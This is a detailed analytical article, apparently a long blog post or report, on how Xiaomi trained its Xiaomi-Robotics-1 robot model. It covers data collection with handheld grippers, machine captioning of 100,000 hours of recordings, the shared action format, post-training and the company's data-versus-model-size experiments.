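In China, a small industry now records data for robot developers. Hu describes stay-at-home mothers and factory workers paid to do this work. Many robotics firms and data providers hire collectors through outsourcing, according to the head of Boyue Technology, a data company cited by Hu. Wang, who works at Boyue, used to deliver food, then gathered data for self-driving cars, and now films tasks such as folding clothes, wiping tables and making sandwiches in homes, hotels and parks. Wang's income can fall to about 5,000 yuan in a month when tasks are scarce or difficult, but Wang considers it a good job for a fourth-tier city. Boyue's head expects the work to keep moving to third- and fourth-tier cities, where land and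 labour cost less.

Another company, Longyu Big Data, has about 100 people on its robot data team, nearly 60% of whom are stay-at-home mothers working part-time. Applicants must be between 18 and 40 and have a high-school education. Home-based collectors earn 3,000 to 4,000 yuan a month. One mother of two uses a gripper device to pick up objects around her home, following daily instructions. On one day in May, she recorded clothing bags, building blocks and toy cars while her children slept.

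Working at home simplifies consent in that the collector agrees to film her own rooms, but her agreement doesn't cover anyone else who lives there. A person who records at home for months also produces many hours in one place, so a client who wants new kitchens has to keep finding new people. An average of 59 hours per scenario would fit this arrangement, but it would fit several others equally well, including teams that spend a week or two at each site.

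Some companies hire collectors directly. In its job advertisement *AI Data Collector*, the robot maker Humanoid seeks people to teleoperate its humanoid robots, carry out set tasks with tools such as UMI, and annotate the results. The same person may handle both robot and gripper data and do much of the labelling, which Xiaomi automated for its corpus.

Lumos, a Chinese start-up that makes a backpack-mounted recording device called FastUMI Pro, has the most ambitious plan. According to KrASIA's *This company has built a backpack-style system for robotics data collection*, Lumos planned to deploy 10,000 of the devices in 2026 in industrial sites, homes, hotels, restaurants, shopping malls and offices. Nothing links the company's data to Xiaomi's. Their lists of locations are similar, but these are obvious places to record everyday work.

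With 10,000 devices, 100,000 hours would take ten hours of recording on each. If Lumos or a rival gets close to that number of devices, datasets as large as Xiaomi's will soon be common. The undisclosed details would then matter more, because a buyer choosing between several large datasets would want to know the tracking accuracy and the number of distinct places in each.

### What Xiaomi released in August

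In the technical report, Xiaomi promised to release code and model checkpoints (the network's trained weights), but did not promise to release the dataset. On 22 July, a few days after the launch, the paper's Hugging Face page still linked to no model or dataset.

Xiaomi announced the open-source release on 5 August. TechNode and ifeng Tech both report that it covers the process from post-training on real robots to deployment and includes code for running the benchmark tests. ifeng Tech adds that the project's code is on GitHub and Hugging Face. Neither article gives the licence or specifies which weights, if any, the release includes. It probably included some weights, since Xiaomi had promised them and post-training code is of little use without a pre-trained model.

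Neither article mentions the 100,000 hours of recordings as part of the release, and there is no sign that Xiaomi has published them. This would match its release of the previous model, Xiaomi-Robotics-0. In May, the Xiaomi Robotics page on Hugging Face offered six versions of that model, one pre-trained and five for simulation benchmarks, but no public datasets. Xiaomi's December release, which TechNode describes as open-source, is also a model rather than a dataset.

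Keeping the corpus private is understandable. It is expensive to host, competitors would benefit from it, and publishing footage from inside people's homes would require broader consent than using it for training. The people who appear in it might reasonably prefer that Xiaomi never release it.

Xiaomi could withhold the footage and still publish details such as the list of tasks, the hours per setting, the number of separate buildings and the measured tracking error. Other laboratories that have the weights can use the released code to adapt and test the model on their own robots, but the release is reported to cover only the stages after pre-training. Anyone who wants to find out whether the hours or the number of places improved the model more would need to record a large corpus of their own.

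## How a vision-language model labelled the recordings

The images and movements in a gripper recording are enough to train a model that moves plausibly, but not one that does what it is told. Suppose there is a mug and a sponge on a table. In some recordings the person reaches for the mug and in others for the sponge, and the first image looks the same in both. Write ℓ for a text that describes the recording, and let o now stand for the images and gripper state alone. A model trained without the text can at best learn

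π(A | o) = Σ_ℓ p(ℓ | o) π(A | o, ℓ)

which is a mixture of everything people did at that table, weighted by how often they did it. A robot running this model would pick up the mug or the sponge more or less at random. If the text is part of the input, the model can learn π(A | o, ℓ) for each ℓ separately, and a user can choose between mug and sponge in words.

Usually a person supplies the text by watching each recording, marking where one task ends and the next begins, and writing a command for each part. Xiaomi Robotics calls this "infeasible" for 100,000 hours, which is a little strong. At twice the running time of the recordings, the work would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 person-years. Making the recordings took a similar amount of labour by estimate, so Xiaomi could probably have paid for the labelling too, but it would have roughly doubled the human work. Machine labelling is also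 easy to repeat when a better model comes out.

Human labels can also be poor. Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026) found in *MolmoAct2* that one robot dataset had only 104 different instructions for its 39,350 episodes, and that data uploaded by volunteers included labels such as "Test run". They had Qwen3.5-27B, the same model that Xiaomi used, rewrite the instructions in their training data. This doubled the number of different instructions to 146,485, though that number does not show whether the instructions are accurate.

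### From recording to caption

Xiaomi's pipeline first cuts each trajectory into clips of equal length. Qwen3.5-27B, a vision-language model, then captions each clip with a state-transition description, which describes how the grippers and the objects they handle change between the start and end of the clip.

Xiaomi's program cuts video into clips and captions them at the same time. Ordinary processors can do the cutting, but the large captioning model needs AI chips, so alternating between the two jobs would leave one set of hardware idle. Some threads (parts of a program that run in parallel) cut clips and store them in working memory, which avoids writing millions of small files to disk and reading them back. Other threads send the clips to the captioning model and keep hundreds of requests in progress at once.

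Xiaomi Robotics says labelling the whole corpus took roughly two weeks (336 hours), so the system processed about 300 hours of recordings per hour. Xiaomi has not published the length of the clips, which determines the number of captions. If the clips last five seconds, there are 72 million captions, and the model wrote about 60 a second. With 500 requests in progress, each could take about eight seconds, which is plausible for a short video. One-second clips would require about 300 captions a second and leave less than two seconds for each request, so the real clips are probably longer.

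Labelling the recordings probably cost a modest amount. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Instruct Your Robot*, put the price of one machine caption at about $0.0011. At that price, 72 million captions would cost about $80,000. Their captioning model uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each word or word fragment, whereas Qwen3.5-27B probably uses all of its parameters. Xiaomi's bill may therefore have been several times higher, though probably still less than the estimated wages for making the recordings.

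### What the captions describe

The following example is invented. Imagine a five-second clip from the middle of a recording in which someone puts away a mug.

- **Ordinary command:** "Put the mug in the cupboard."
- **State-transition description:** "The right gripper holds a white mug by the handle and lifts it from the table to the height of the middle shelf. The left gripper pulls the cupboard door from half open to fully open. At the end, the mug is in front of the shelf and still in the gripper."

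The command applies to the whole recording, including the seconds before anyone touched the mug, while the description applies only to this clip. The description specifies what each gripper does, in which direction, and the final state of the scene. The captioning model processes the whole clip, so it can describe the outcome. During training, the robot model receives an image from some point in the clip along with the description, and has to predict the movements that lead to the described outcome. This is easier than following a person's command because the description already includes some information about those movements.

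Descriptions of this kind also work for clips cut at arbitrary points. There may be no sensible command for a five-second clip in which a door is half open, but there is nearly always some change to describe. An average episode lasts two and a half minutes, so it gets 30 captions at five seconds per clip, compared with one if the whole episode were labelled with a short command.

In *FineVLA*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether detailed text improves robot policies. They trained policies with short commands, averaging 9 words, and with step-by-step descriptions, averaging 97. On a real two-armed robot, the policy trained with commands alone scored 49.9 out of 100, the one trained with descriptions alone scored 54.4, and the one trained with an equal mixture scored 62.7. The mixture helped most with details that the commands left out. On a task that depended on whether an object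 was standing or lying, the score rose from 24 to 47.

This is limited support for Xiaomi's choice of detailed text. People had corrected the descriptions, each task variant had only ten trials, and the policies did not all train on the same selection of recordings. The best result came from mixing long descriptions with short instructions. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on long descriptions gets too little practice with the short wording people normally use. Xiaomi introduces ordinary instructions only in post-training and reports no test of mixing them in from the start.

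The content of a caption also matters. In a simulated kitchen with 17 tasks, Kim and colleagues compared short task labels with four kinds of longer caption. Captions about the movement of the gripper and objects, the kind closest to Xiaomi's, raised the average success rate only from 44% to 46%, but raised it from 38% to 75% on the task of sliding a dishwasher rack. Captions about the arm's posture or the reason for each step were much less useful. On some tasks, the short label did better than all four kinds of caption.

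The researchers also looked at which parts of the text the policy attended to as it closed a toaster oven. After training with short labels, the policy gave nearly all its attention to the marker at the start of the text and almost none to the command. After training with movement captions, it attended to words such as "oven door", "push" and "away". This is one example, and attention is only a rough guide to what a network uses. But it makes sense that a model would ignore a command if the picture already makes the task obvious.

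### What equal-length cutting loses

Cutting a recording at fixed intervals can split an action across two clips. If a clip ends while the gripper is still approaching a mug, the captioning model has too little information to determine whether the person was reaching for the mug or the kettle behind it. A clip may also contain the end of one action and the start of the next.

Li, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Vision-Language-Action Model Pretraining for Robotic Manipulation with Real-Life Human Activity Videos*, tested how the choice of where to cut videos of bare hands affects a model trained on them. They cut the videos either every second or when a hand slowed down, which usually marks the change from one action to another. They trained a model on each set and had it predict how a hand 20 centimetres from an object would reach for it in an unfamiliar room. On average, the predicted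 fingers came within 9.9 centimetres of the object when the training videos were cut at slowdowns, and within 10.5 when they were cut every second. The researchers attribute the difference to clips that contained several actions, which were harder to caption.

That loss is small, and it could be even smaller for Xiaomi because its captions don't have to reduce a clip to one named action. But Xiaomi's clips are probably longer than a second and so contain more actions.

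Clip boundaries also cause a problem for action chunks, which can run past the end of a clip into movements that its caption doesn't cover. With five-second clips and one-second chunks, this would affect every chunk that starts in the last second, or a fifth of all starting points. Li and colleagues exclude the movements beyond the end of a clip when they calculate the training error. Xiaomi doesn't explain how it handles them.

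Software can also cut recordings by task. *From Foundation to Application* (2026), which covers training and deploying VLA models and was published in the same month as Xiaomi's report, describes a pipeline where the newer Qwen3.6-27B finds the boundaries. The model starts a new segment only when the person or robot switches to another object, changes the type of action or pauses for a while. Grasping, carrying and releasing one object therefore count as one segment. The model also writes one instruction for the whole video, which would preserve the overall purpose that five-second captions lose.

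However, this method depends on the model getting the times right, and badly timed text can do more harm than crude cuts. Li and colleagues also trained a model on the original human-written annotations for their videos, many of which had imprecise start and end times or the wrong level of detail. That model's predicted fingers came within 14.1 centimetres of the object, compared with 8.8 centimetres for the model trained on the full machine-labelled dataset. Xiaomi's method avoids bad timing because each caption covers exactly the seconds in its clip.

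### How often captions are wrong

Xiaomi has not published an error rate for its captions or a comparison with human labels. Xin calls the labelling high-quality but gives no figure, and TechNode's summary of the August release mentions neither the captions nor the labelling code. Research on other machine-labelled data is the best available guide to the captions' accuracy.

Models are accurate when the label is simple. In *Physical Words* (2026), a GPT model chose action names from a fixed list and agreed with human labels on 95% of 500 samples. Its mistakes mostly involved ambiguous or incidental movements, such as fingers tapping on a table during a pause, which it labelled a "click". *Action Intent as a Bridge* (2026) reports an audit of machine labels for videos of people. The instructions were correct 96.7% of the time and the labels for grasping 96.4%, but the labels for moving an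 object only 82.4%. Human annotators corrected the errors before training.

Full descriptions are harder. Hu and colleagues collected 500 robot videos and 11,631 human-checked facts about them, then had several models describe the videos. Qwen3.5-Plus, a much larger relative of Xiaomi's captioning model, left out far more than it made up, scoring 91.2% for not inventing actions but only 55.1% for covering the facts. When asked directly, it correctly identified the active arm 73.1% of the time and the final arrangement of the scene 57.1% of the time, both of which a state-transition description depends on. GPT-5.4 was better on the arm (84.6%) but only slightly better on the final arrangement (59.9%).

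These figures do not apply directly to Xiaomi's captions. The test videos contained more than four steps on average, so Xiaomi's short clips should be easier to describe, but its captioning model is much smaller. Still, if the captions are as detailed as Xiaomi suggests, more than a few percent of them probably contain a mistake.

A vision-language model writes better captions when it is told what the person was trying to do. Adding the task instruction raised Qwen3.5-Plus's overall caption score from 72.4% to 76.6%. *InstructVLA* (2025) found a large drop in quality when GPT-4o, an older model, labelled robot data from three images without a human instruction. In one case, GPT-4o reversed the order of the actions. Xiaomi may well have a task name for each recording, since it counts the tasks in its corpus, but it doesn't mention giving these names to the captioning model.

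### What a wrong caption does to the robot model

A wrong caption does not change the recorded movements. What suffers is the connection between words and movements. If a share ε of the captions are wrong at random, the model learns approximately

(1 − ε) π(A | o, ℓ) + ε π(A | o)

If 10% of the captions were wrong, a model trained on them would follow the text nine times out of ten and otherwise do something people often do in similar scenes. Post-training on better text could correct some of these errors. Omissions do less harm, because a caption that doesn't say which arm to use leaves the choice open.

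Consistent errors are worse. If the captioning model regularly confuses left and right, the robot model will learn the wrong meanings of those words, and more recordings with the same error will reinforce the mistake.

Another experiment by Li and colleagues gives the most direct evidence of how caption quality affects results. They normally drew the hand's path on the video frames to help the captioning model. When they left the path out, the predicted fingers came within 11.7 centimetres of the object, instead of 9.9. This loss is three times as large as the one from fixed-length cuts, so Xiaomi may gain more from improving the captions than from finding better places to cut. *Physical Words*, however, reports that its robot performed tasks reliably despite a label error rate of about 5%, and takes this as a sign that a few bad labels do little harm.

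Xiaomi could find some errors automatically with a program that compares the captions with the recorded movements, for example to check whether the right gripper closed or moved upwards as described. *Action Intent as a Bridge* already derives its labels for robot data from measured coordinates, and lists them as 100% accurate. A person would still need to check claims about objects, but if about 10% of captions are wrong, a random sample of 900 would be enough to estimate the error rate to within about two percentage points.

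## How gripper recordings were made usable by robots

Gripper recordings contain no joint angles, so a robot cannot replay them directly. Sanbei points out that robots also differ in the control signals they take.

Xiaomi put all its data, from both handheld grippers and robots, into one format that describes how the gripper moves and leaves out the arm's joints. After pre-training the model on the corpus, Xiaomi trained it on about 10,000 more hours of data, most of them recorded on robots.

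### One format for grippers and robots

As in the original UMI, each target is the gripper's future pose relative to its current one, aₜ₊ₖ = Tₜ⁻¹ Tₜ₊ₖ. Xiaomi Robotics also uses this format for robot recordings. On a robot, T is the gripper's pose measured from the robot's base, which software can calculate from the joint angles. On a handheld gripper, T is the pose in the tracking software's coordinates.

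Suppose a person in a kitchen and a robot in a laboratory each move a gripper 5 centimetres straight ahead without turning it. Positions are in metres.

| | Handheld gripper | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the coordinates | a corner of the kitchen | the robot's base |
| Position before | (1.20, 0.40, 0.90) | (0.50, 0.10, 0.30) |
| Position after | (1.20, 0.45, 0.90) | (0.55, 0.10, 0.30) |
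| Direction the gripper points | along the second axis | along the first axis |
| Movement as forward, left, up | (0.05, 0, 0) | (0.05, 0, 0) |

The last row is Rₜᵀ(pₜ₊ₖ − pₜ), where p is the gripper's position and the columns of Rₜ are its forward, left and up directions. In the kitchen, the gripper pointed and moved along the second axis, so all 5 centimetres count as forward. The robot's gripper pointed and moved along the first axis, so its movement is also 5 centimetres forward. The model trains on the last row, where the two movements are identical.

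Actions from different devices match only if "forward" is the same axis on each, and manufacturers follow different conventions. If forward is the third axis on another arm, moving 5 centimetres forward is recorded as (0, 0, 0.05), which means 5 centimetres up in the table's convention. Xiaomi therefore gave the gripper axes the same orientation in all its robot and UMI data, in both stages of training. This takes one fixed correction per type of device. If the rotation C relates the device's axes to the common ones, the corrected action is C⁻¹aC, and the recordings need no further changes.

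Xiaomi mentions aligning the directions of the axes, but not which point on the gripper counts as its position. The choice of point matters only when the gripper turns. If a gripper turns 10 degrees around its fingertips, a device that measures position at the fingertips records no displacement, while one that measures it 10 centimetres further back records 1.7 centimetres. Xiaomi may have corrected for this without writing about it, or the model may learn the difference from robot data.

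Even identical numbers can have different effects when the gripper touches something. When a person wipes a table, the gripper's recorded position is at the surface. A robot arm often presses on a surface by aiming slightly below it, so that the motors keep pushing. If it aims exactly at the recorded position, it may barely touch the table. In Xiaomi's formula, the later pose is a "target" pose, which for a robot could be the position it was aiming for. A handheld gripper has no separate target, so Xiaomi presumably uses the position the gripper actually reached. The model would then have to learn from the robot data how hard a robot should push.

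### Wheels and waists

Some of Xiaomi's robots also drive and move at the waist. Xiaomi records driving as the velocity of the base, and waist movement as a change from the current position. Recordings from every device use the same format, a list of numbers with places for all the parts a robot might have. For a handheld gripper, the places for the base and waist are empty.

The obvious way to fill them would be with zeros, but a zero in the place for the base is an instruction to stand still. After 100,000 hours of such zeros, the model would have learned never to drive. Xiaomi instead leaves missing parts out of the training error. If eⱼ is the error in the j-th number, the total is

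Σⱼ mⱼ eⱼ²

with mⱼ = 1 for parts the device has and mⱼ = 0 for parts it lacks. Whatever the model predicts for the base while training on a gripper recording, it receives no correction.

This avoids teaching the model something false, but it also means the model learns nothing from the corpus about when to drive. When someone carries a shoe two metres across a room, the handheld gripper records a two-metre movement. A robot would drive those two metres and hold its arm nearly still, and because its gripper pose is relative to the base, the recorded arm movement would be close to zero. Xiaomi does not explain what it does with recordings of people walking, which could be harmful if the model learns to stretch out its arm for something it should drive towards. Tidying a living room requires knowing when to drive, and the model has to learn that from the robot data.

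### How the model produces a movement

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 consists of two connected networks. Qwen3-VL, an existing vision-language model, processes the camera images and the text. A smaller diffusion transformer takes the results and the robot's state and generates an action chunk. In the middle-sized of the three versions, Qwen3-VL has 4.4 billion parameters and the diffusion transformer has 604 million. The smallest version has 2.6 billion parameters in total and the largest has 10.5 billion. Qwen3-VL processes the scene only once per chunk and stores its intermediate results, so only the smaller network has to run repeatedly.

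The diffusion transformer learns by flow matching, a method of training a network to turn random noise into realistic examples. During training, the software takes a recorded action chunk a and a chunk of pure noise ε, and blends them:

ã = τa + (1 − τ)ε

Here τ lies between 0 (all noise) and almost 1 (nearly all recording). The network receives the blend and predicts a − ε, the direction from the noise to the recording. The training error is the squared difference between the predicted and the true direction.

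The network generates a new chunk by starting from noise and taking five steps, each covering a fifth of the way. Suppose one number in the chunk has a correct value of 1 and a random starting value of −1. The direction is 1 − (−1) = 2, so each step adds 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, and the number goes from −1 to −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. In practice the correct value is unavailable, so the network estimates the direction again at every step.

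Starting from noise helps when there are several good ways to do something. Suppose a robot can go around a vase on the left or on the right. A network trained to output a single path that minimises average squared error will tend to send the robot down the middle, into the vase. With flow matching, different starting noise can produce a path on either side.

Xiaomi also trains the network more on noisier blends. With its settings, about 65% of all the training blends are more than half noise. These blends are probably harder because they contain little information about the right movement, so the network has to predict it from the images and text.

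During training, Qwen3-VL predicts movements too. It outputs several candidate chunks and estimates how far each is from the recorded one. Only the closest candidate counts towards the movement error, so the others can represent different ways of doing the task. Xiaomi Robotics added this to speed up training and to make Qwen3-VL pick out features of the scene that matter for movement. The diffusion transformer performed worse when it had access to the candidates. The researchers suspect that it copied them instead of using the images and the instruction, so they now hide the candidates from it.

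Pre-training on gripper recordings alone could make Qwen3-VL forget much of what it learned from the web, including what most objects are called. One sample in ten during pre-training is therefore an ordinary vision-language example, and the other nine are UMI recordings. The examples come from a collection made for the previous model. As Xiaomi Robotics described in February, it contains more than 80 million samples, in which the model has to locate objects, answer questions about pictures, write captions or plan tasks. The complete training error is

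L = L_flow + L_candidates + 0.1 L_text

where L_text measures how well the model predicts the next word in these examples.

The previous model trained on a higher share of vision-language examples, one in seven, and after pre-training it matched the original Qwen3-VL on several vision-language benchmarks. Xiaomi reports no such comparison for Xiaomi-Robotics-1, so it is unclear how much general knowledge the model retained after much longer training on movements.

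### Post-training for robot bodies and ordinary commands

After pre-training, the model can predict how a handheld gripper should move to bring about a described change. Post-training aims to teach it to control actual robots and to follow the kind of command a person would give. The Xiaomi Robotics launch page calls these aims embodiment alignment and instruction alignment.

To follow commands, the model must learn to infer steps that the command leaves out. A state-transition description may include the left gripper opening the cupboard door, but "Put the mug in the cupboard" doesn't, so the model has to infer from the image that the door is closed and needs opening first.

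The post-training error has the same formula as before, but the data are different:

| Data | Hours | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi's own robot recordings | over 7,200 | 85% |
| UMI recordings with human-written commands | over 1,000 | 5% |
| Open robot datasets | roughly 1,800 | 5% |
| Vision-language examples | – | 5% |

The figure for the open datasets is the 10,000-hour total minus the other figures. These datasets include DROID, Google's RT-1 data and Bridge V2, which was recorded with a small, inexpensive arm.

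Xiaomi's own recordings come from two-armed robots and from mobile robots with arms. People cut them into clips by task, and Qwen3.5 wrote a command for each clip. These clips are easier for a machine to label than the corpus, because a person has already decided where each task begins and ends. For the UMI recordings in this stage, people cut the clips and wrote the commands themselves. Xiaomi also removed idle stretches from the post-training data, since training on them could have taught a robot to pause for no reason.

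The training stage meant for robots also includes 1,000 hours of UMI recordings with ordinary commands, which probably help the model connect commands with descriptions. In the corpus, all the text is descriptive and all the movements come from handheld grippers. The robot data differs in both text and movements, while these UMI recordings differ only in text, so the model can learn from them that a command and a description may call for the same movement. Xiaomi has not tested what happens without them, and at 5% of the samples they may not matter much.

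Xiaomi's own robots account for an even larger share of the samples than of the hours. Training samples an average hour from them more than twice as often as an hour of the UMI recordings, and about four times as often as an hour from the open datasets. Counting the open datasets, 90% of the samples in this stage come from robots. The corpus, with its machine-written descriptions, is not used in this stage. The model may forget some of what it learned from the corpus, but a robot needs accurate control of its own arms, and the last stage of training usually has a strong influence on how a model behaves.

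Xiaomi could instead have mixed everything from the start. Sampled in proportion to their hours, the post-training recordings would have made up only about 9% of the movement data. Sanbei argues that direct mixing would leave the model without a consistent way to represent actions and unable to carry out instructions. This claim seems too strong, since the shared format already makes the arm movements consistent and Xiaomi could have sampled the robot data more heavily. The company reports no experiment comparing the two approaches.

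The robot keeps moving while the model computes, and neither kind of alignment accounts for this delay. Xiaomi Robotics handled it in the previous model by feeding in the movements the robot was already committed to making, up to six steps or a fifth of a second, and training the model to continue from them. This made the motion smoother but gave the model another way to copy earlier movements, because each movement is usually similar to the last. The researchers therefore prevented the later steps of the chunk from using the committed movements, which forced the model to rely on the images and the instruction. They used the same method when they fine-tuned Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on new tasks.

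### How much robot data Xiaomi still needed

Xiaomi used 7,200 hours of robot data in post-training, which is a lot by the standards of the field. It is more than twice the size of AgiBot World Beta and nearly ten times the 738 hours that Xiaomi recorded for its previous model. The launch page calls it "a modest amount", which is true compared with 100,000 hours. At AgiBot World's rate of about 30 hours per robot, Xiaomi would have needed 240 robots to record this data, though it could have run fewer for longer.

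The company recorded these hours in real homes, with tasks such as tidying a sofa, sorting a shoe cabinet and putting away kitchenware. So at least a company with Xiaomi's resources can collect thousands of hours of robot data outside a laboratory. This weakens the argument that only handheld grippers can reach varied places, although Xiaomi hasn't said how many homes it used. The grippers are probably still much cheaper for each additional home.

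"Embodiment-free" therefore accurately describes the pre-training data, but not how Xiaomi trained the finished model. Xiaomi uses the term only for pre-training, but a reader who sees it beside the claim about breaking the data bottleneck could easily conclude that the robots learned without robot data.

It is hard to tell how much of this robot data the model needed, because Xiaomi did not vary the amount of robot data while keeping pre-training the same. That experiment would show how many hours of robot data the gripper recordings can replace. Xiaomi did test how the amount of pre-training data affects success on real robots, and every version of the model in those tests also went through post-training. To limit overfitting, Xiaomi used only a varied subset of its own robot recordings for these tests, and it did not publish the subset's size. This suggests that many of the 7,200 hours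 were similar to one another and that a smaller, more varied set might do nearly as well.

Xiaomi also reports no trial in which a robot ran the model straight after pre-training. Chi and colleagues trained their policies without robot data, so such data is not always necessary. However, each policy did a single task, on fixed arms with the same fingers and camera as the handheld device. Xiaomi wanted one model to do many tasks on several robots, some of them on wheels, and the corpus has no examples of driving.

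Someone with a different robot would probably also need to record data on that robot. The shared format lets the model output a gripper movement for almost any arm, but it doesn't include how far that arm can reach or how quickly it responds.

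## Experiments that varied the amount of training data

Xiaomi ran two experiments to measure how much the gripper recordings help. In the first, it trained models on different amounts of data and checked how well they predicted movements in recordings they had not seen. In the second, it put the same models through post-training and had robots do household chores in unfamiliar places. More data improved the results in both. The first experiment also suggests that data matters more than model size, but the second gives that idea little support.

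### Predicting recorded movements

For the first experiment, Xiaomi trained its middle-sized model, which has about 5 billion parameters, on about 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of gripper recordings. Each dataset was therefore twice as large as the one before. Xiaomi scored the models by validation action error, the average squared difference between the predicted movements and the ones people actually made:

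E = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖âᵢ − aᵢ‖²

Here aᵢ is a recorded movement, âᵢ is the model's prediction, and N is the number of movements in recordings held out of training. If a person moved the gripper 5 centimetres forward and the model predicted 4 centimetres forward and 1 to the left, the squared error would be 1² + 1² = 2, ignoring rotation and any rescaling of the units. An error of 4 centimetres in one direction would have a squared error of 16, so a few large mistakes can outweigh many small ones.

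The model overfitted on the two smallest datasets. When training repeats the same recordings many times, a large network can start to memorise them, so its predictions keep improving for those recordings but get worse for new ones. The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models when training robots* points out that Xiaomi's chart shows this worsening late in training. Xiaomi stopped the runs on the two smallest datasets early. On 10,000 and 20,000 hours, the error kept falling as training continued, and the larger dataset gave the better result.

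Xiaomi then compared this model with a smaller one (2.6 billion parameters) and a larger one (10.5 billion), training all three on 20,000 hours. Larger models predicted better, but the differences were smaller than those between datasets. Xiaomi inferred that data volume was now the main bottleneck.

The overfitting is good evidence that 2,500 and 5,000 hours were too little data for a model of this size. At 20,000 hours, the model no longer overfit. If its error was still falling when training ended, training longer on the same recordings might also have improved it. So the experiment shows that more data helps, but it doesn't establish that data was the main limit at 20,000 hours.

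The comparison of model sizes supports Xiaomi's inference more directly, at least for prediction error. However, lower prediction error does not always mean better behaviour. In the earlier example of the robot and the vase, half the people in the recordings might pass 10 centimetres to the left of the vase and half 10 centimetres to the right. A model that also picks a side at random would match the recording half the time and miss by 20 centimetres the other half, for an average squared error of 200 square centimetres. A model that always steers straight into the vase would miss by 10 centimetres every time, so it would score better, with an average squared error of 100, despite hitting the vase.

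Most movements leave less choice than this, and the captions narrow it further, so validation error is still a reasonable way to compare similar models. Small differences are harder to interpret, and they can matter more than they seem to because one failed step can ruin a whole chore. If a chore has 20 steps, raising the success rate of each step from 97.6% to 98.8% raises that of the whole chore from about 62% to 79%. A modest improvement in prediction could therefore make a robot much more likely to finish a chore.

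### Doing chores in unfamiliar places

The second experiment tested this on robots. Xiaomi gave each model the same post-training and then had it do the four out-of-the-box chores: storing shoes, packing a bag, organising a table and tidying a sofa. Post-training had covered these tasks, but in other places and with other objects.

There was also a baseline with no pre-training on gripper recordings. It started from the ordinary Qwen3-VL vision-language model and went straight to post-training.

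| Model size (parameters) | Gripper recordings in pre-training | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | none | 26% |
| 5 billion | 2,500 hours | 53% |
| 5 billion | 5,000 hours | between 53% and 69% |
| 5 billion | 10,000 hours | 69% |
| 5 billion | 20,000 hours | 75% |
| 2.6 billion | 20,000 hours | 61% |
| 10.5 billion | 20,000 hours | 79% |

An important strength of this test is that the 5-billion-parameter models had identical post-training, so differences between them should come from pre-training or chance. The test also measures whether the robot finishes the job, which is what a user would care about.

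Storing shoes improved most, from no successes with the baseline to a 75% success rate with 20,000 hours of pre-training. Xiaomi reports that pre-training data helped most on tasks that involve a lot of contact with objects. This is a little surprising because a handheld gripper does not record force. Perhaps much of the skill is in approaching a shoe from the right angle and closing the gripper in the right place, which the recordings capture.

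Model size also made the most difference on the shoe task, where success rose from 58% with the smallest model to 75% with the middle one and 92% with the largest. On the sofa task, the largest model did slightly worse than the middle one (77% against 80%).

If the overall rate is a plain average of the four tasks, the shoe task accounts for the whole improvement between the two larger models. Its 17-point gain adds about 4 points to the average, which matches the 4-point rise in the overall rate. Both models averaged about 75% across the other three tasks. By the same calculation, the smallest model averaged 62% on those three, so the larger models' improvement over it extended beyond the shoe task.

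### What the baseline shows

The 26% baseline is roughly the success rate that Xiaomi's robot recordings and Qwen3-VL's knowledge from the web produce without the gripper recordings. Adding 2,500 hours of gripper recordings more than doubled the rate, to 53%. This is the clearest evidence in either experiment that gripper recordings help robots.

The Decoder reports that success rose from about 25% to 75% as Xiaomi increased the amount of training data, but it doesn't mention that the lower figure comes from a model trained with no gripper data. Adding the first 2,500 hours produced more than half of the rise, 27 of 49 percentage points. Increasing the data eightfold, to 20,000 hours, added the other 22.

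Later hours therefore helped much less than early ones. The first 2,500 hours added about 11 points per 1,000 hours, the next 17,500 about 1.3, and the final 10,000 only 0.6. A much smaller company could also record 2,500 hours. That is less data than AgiBot World Beta contains, and it would take two and a half person-years at 1,000 usable hours per person per year.

The later hours of data look better when measured by failures. The first 2,500 hours cut the failure rate from 74% to 47%, a drop of a little over a third, and the next 17,500 cut it to 25%, a drop of almost half. A robot that fails every second attempt is not much use in a home, so someone who wants a dependable one has good reason to pay for the later hours, even though each of them improves the robot less.

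The baseline's diffusion transformer had no earlier training on movements, so it had to learn to produce them during post-training. Some of the increase from 26% to 53% may therefore come from more training rather than from the data itself. Xiaomi could test this by post-training the baseline for longer, though that might also make it overfit the robot recordings.

The baseline also doesn't show that gripper recordings are as good as robot recordings. To test that, Xiaomi would need to pre-train one model on 2,500 hours of gripper data and another on 2,500 hours of teleoperation, then compare them. Even if teleoperation did better, gripper data could still be better value because it is cheaper to record. A company deciding which to collect would learn more from a comparison at equal cost.

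### Whether data mattered more than model size

In the robot trials, data and model size both affected performance, and Xiaomi describes them as complementary ways to improve it. A fair comparison needs a common unit, usually a doubling. The amount of data doubled three times, from 2,500 to 20,000 hours, and model size roughly doubled twice, from 2.6 billion to 10.5 billion parameters.

| | More data | Larger model |
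|---|---|---|
| Overall success | 53% to 75% | 61% to 79% |
| Doublings | 3 | 2 |
| Points gained per doubling | about 7 | 9 |
| Reduction in failures per doubling | 19% | 27% |
| Points gained in the last doubling | 6 | 4 |

Averaged over the whole range, doubling the model's size helped slightly more than doubling the data, whether one counts successes or failures. In the offline curves, doubling the data appears to help more, and some headlines claimed that it did.

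The last row shows a larger gain from doubling the data than from doubling the model's size, but the two doublings started from different models. Both series include the model with 5 billion parameters and 20,000 hours of data. Doubling the data to reach this model added 6 points, and doubling the size to reach it added 14. Doubling the size again added 4. The experiment didn't double the data again, so a developer who has this model can't tell from the results whether to buy more data or train a larger model.

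The step from the baseline's zero hours of data to 2,500 hours is not a doubling, and it has no equivalent for model size because a model can't have zero parameters. Including that step would make data look far more important than model size, with a gain of 49 points against 18.

One possible reason model size mattered more on robots than in the offline test is that the larger models contain larger versions of Qwen3-VL, which probably recognise more objects and understand commands better. That could help a robot find an unfamiliar shoe when given only the command "put away the shoes". It may help less in the offline test, where the caption already describes what the gripper does and how the scene changes. If this explanation is right, some of the apparent gain from size comes from what the larger Qwen3-VL models had learned from the web.

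It is also possible that the difference between 7 and 9 points per doubling is just noise.

### How much the robot trials can establish

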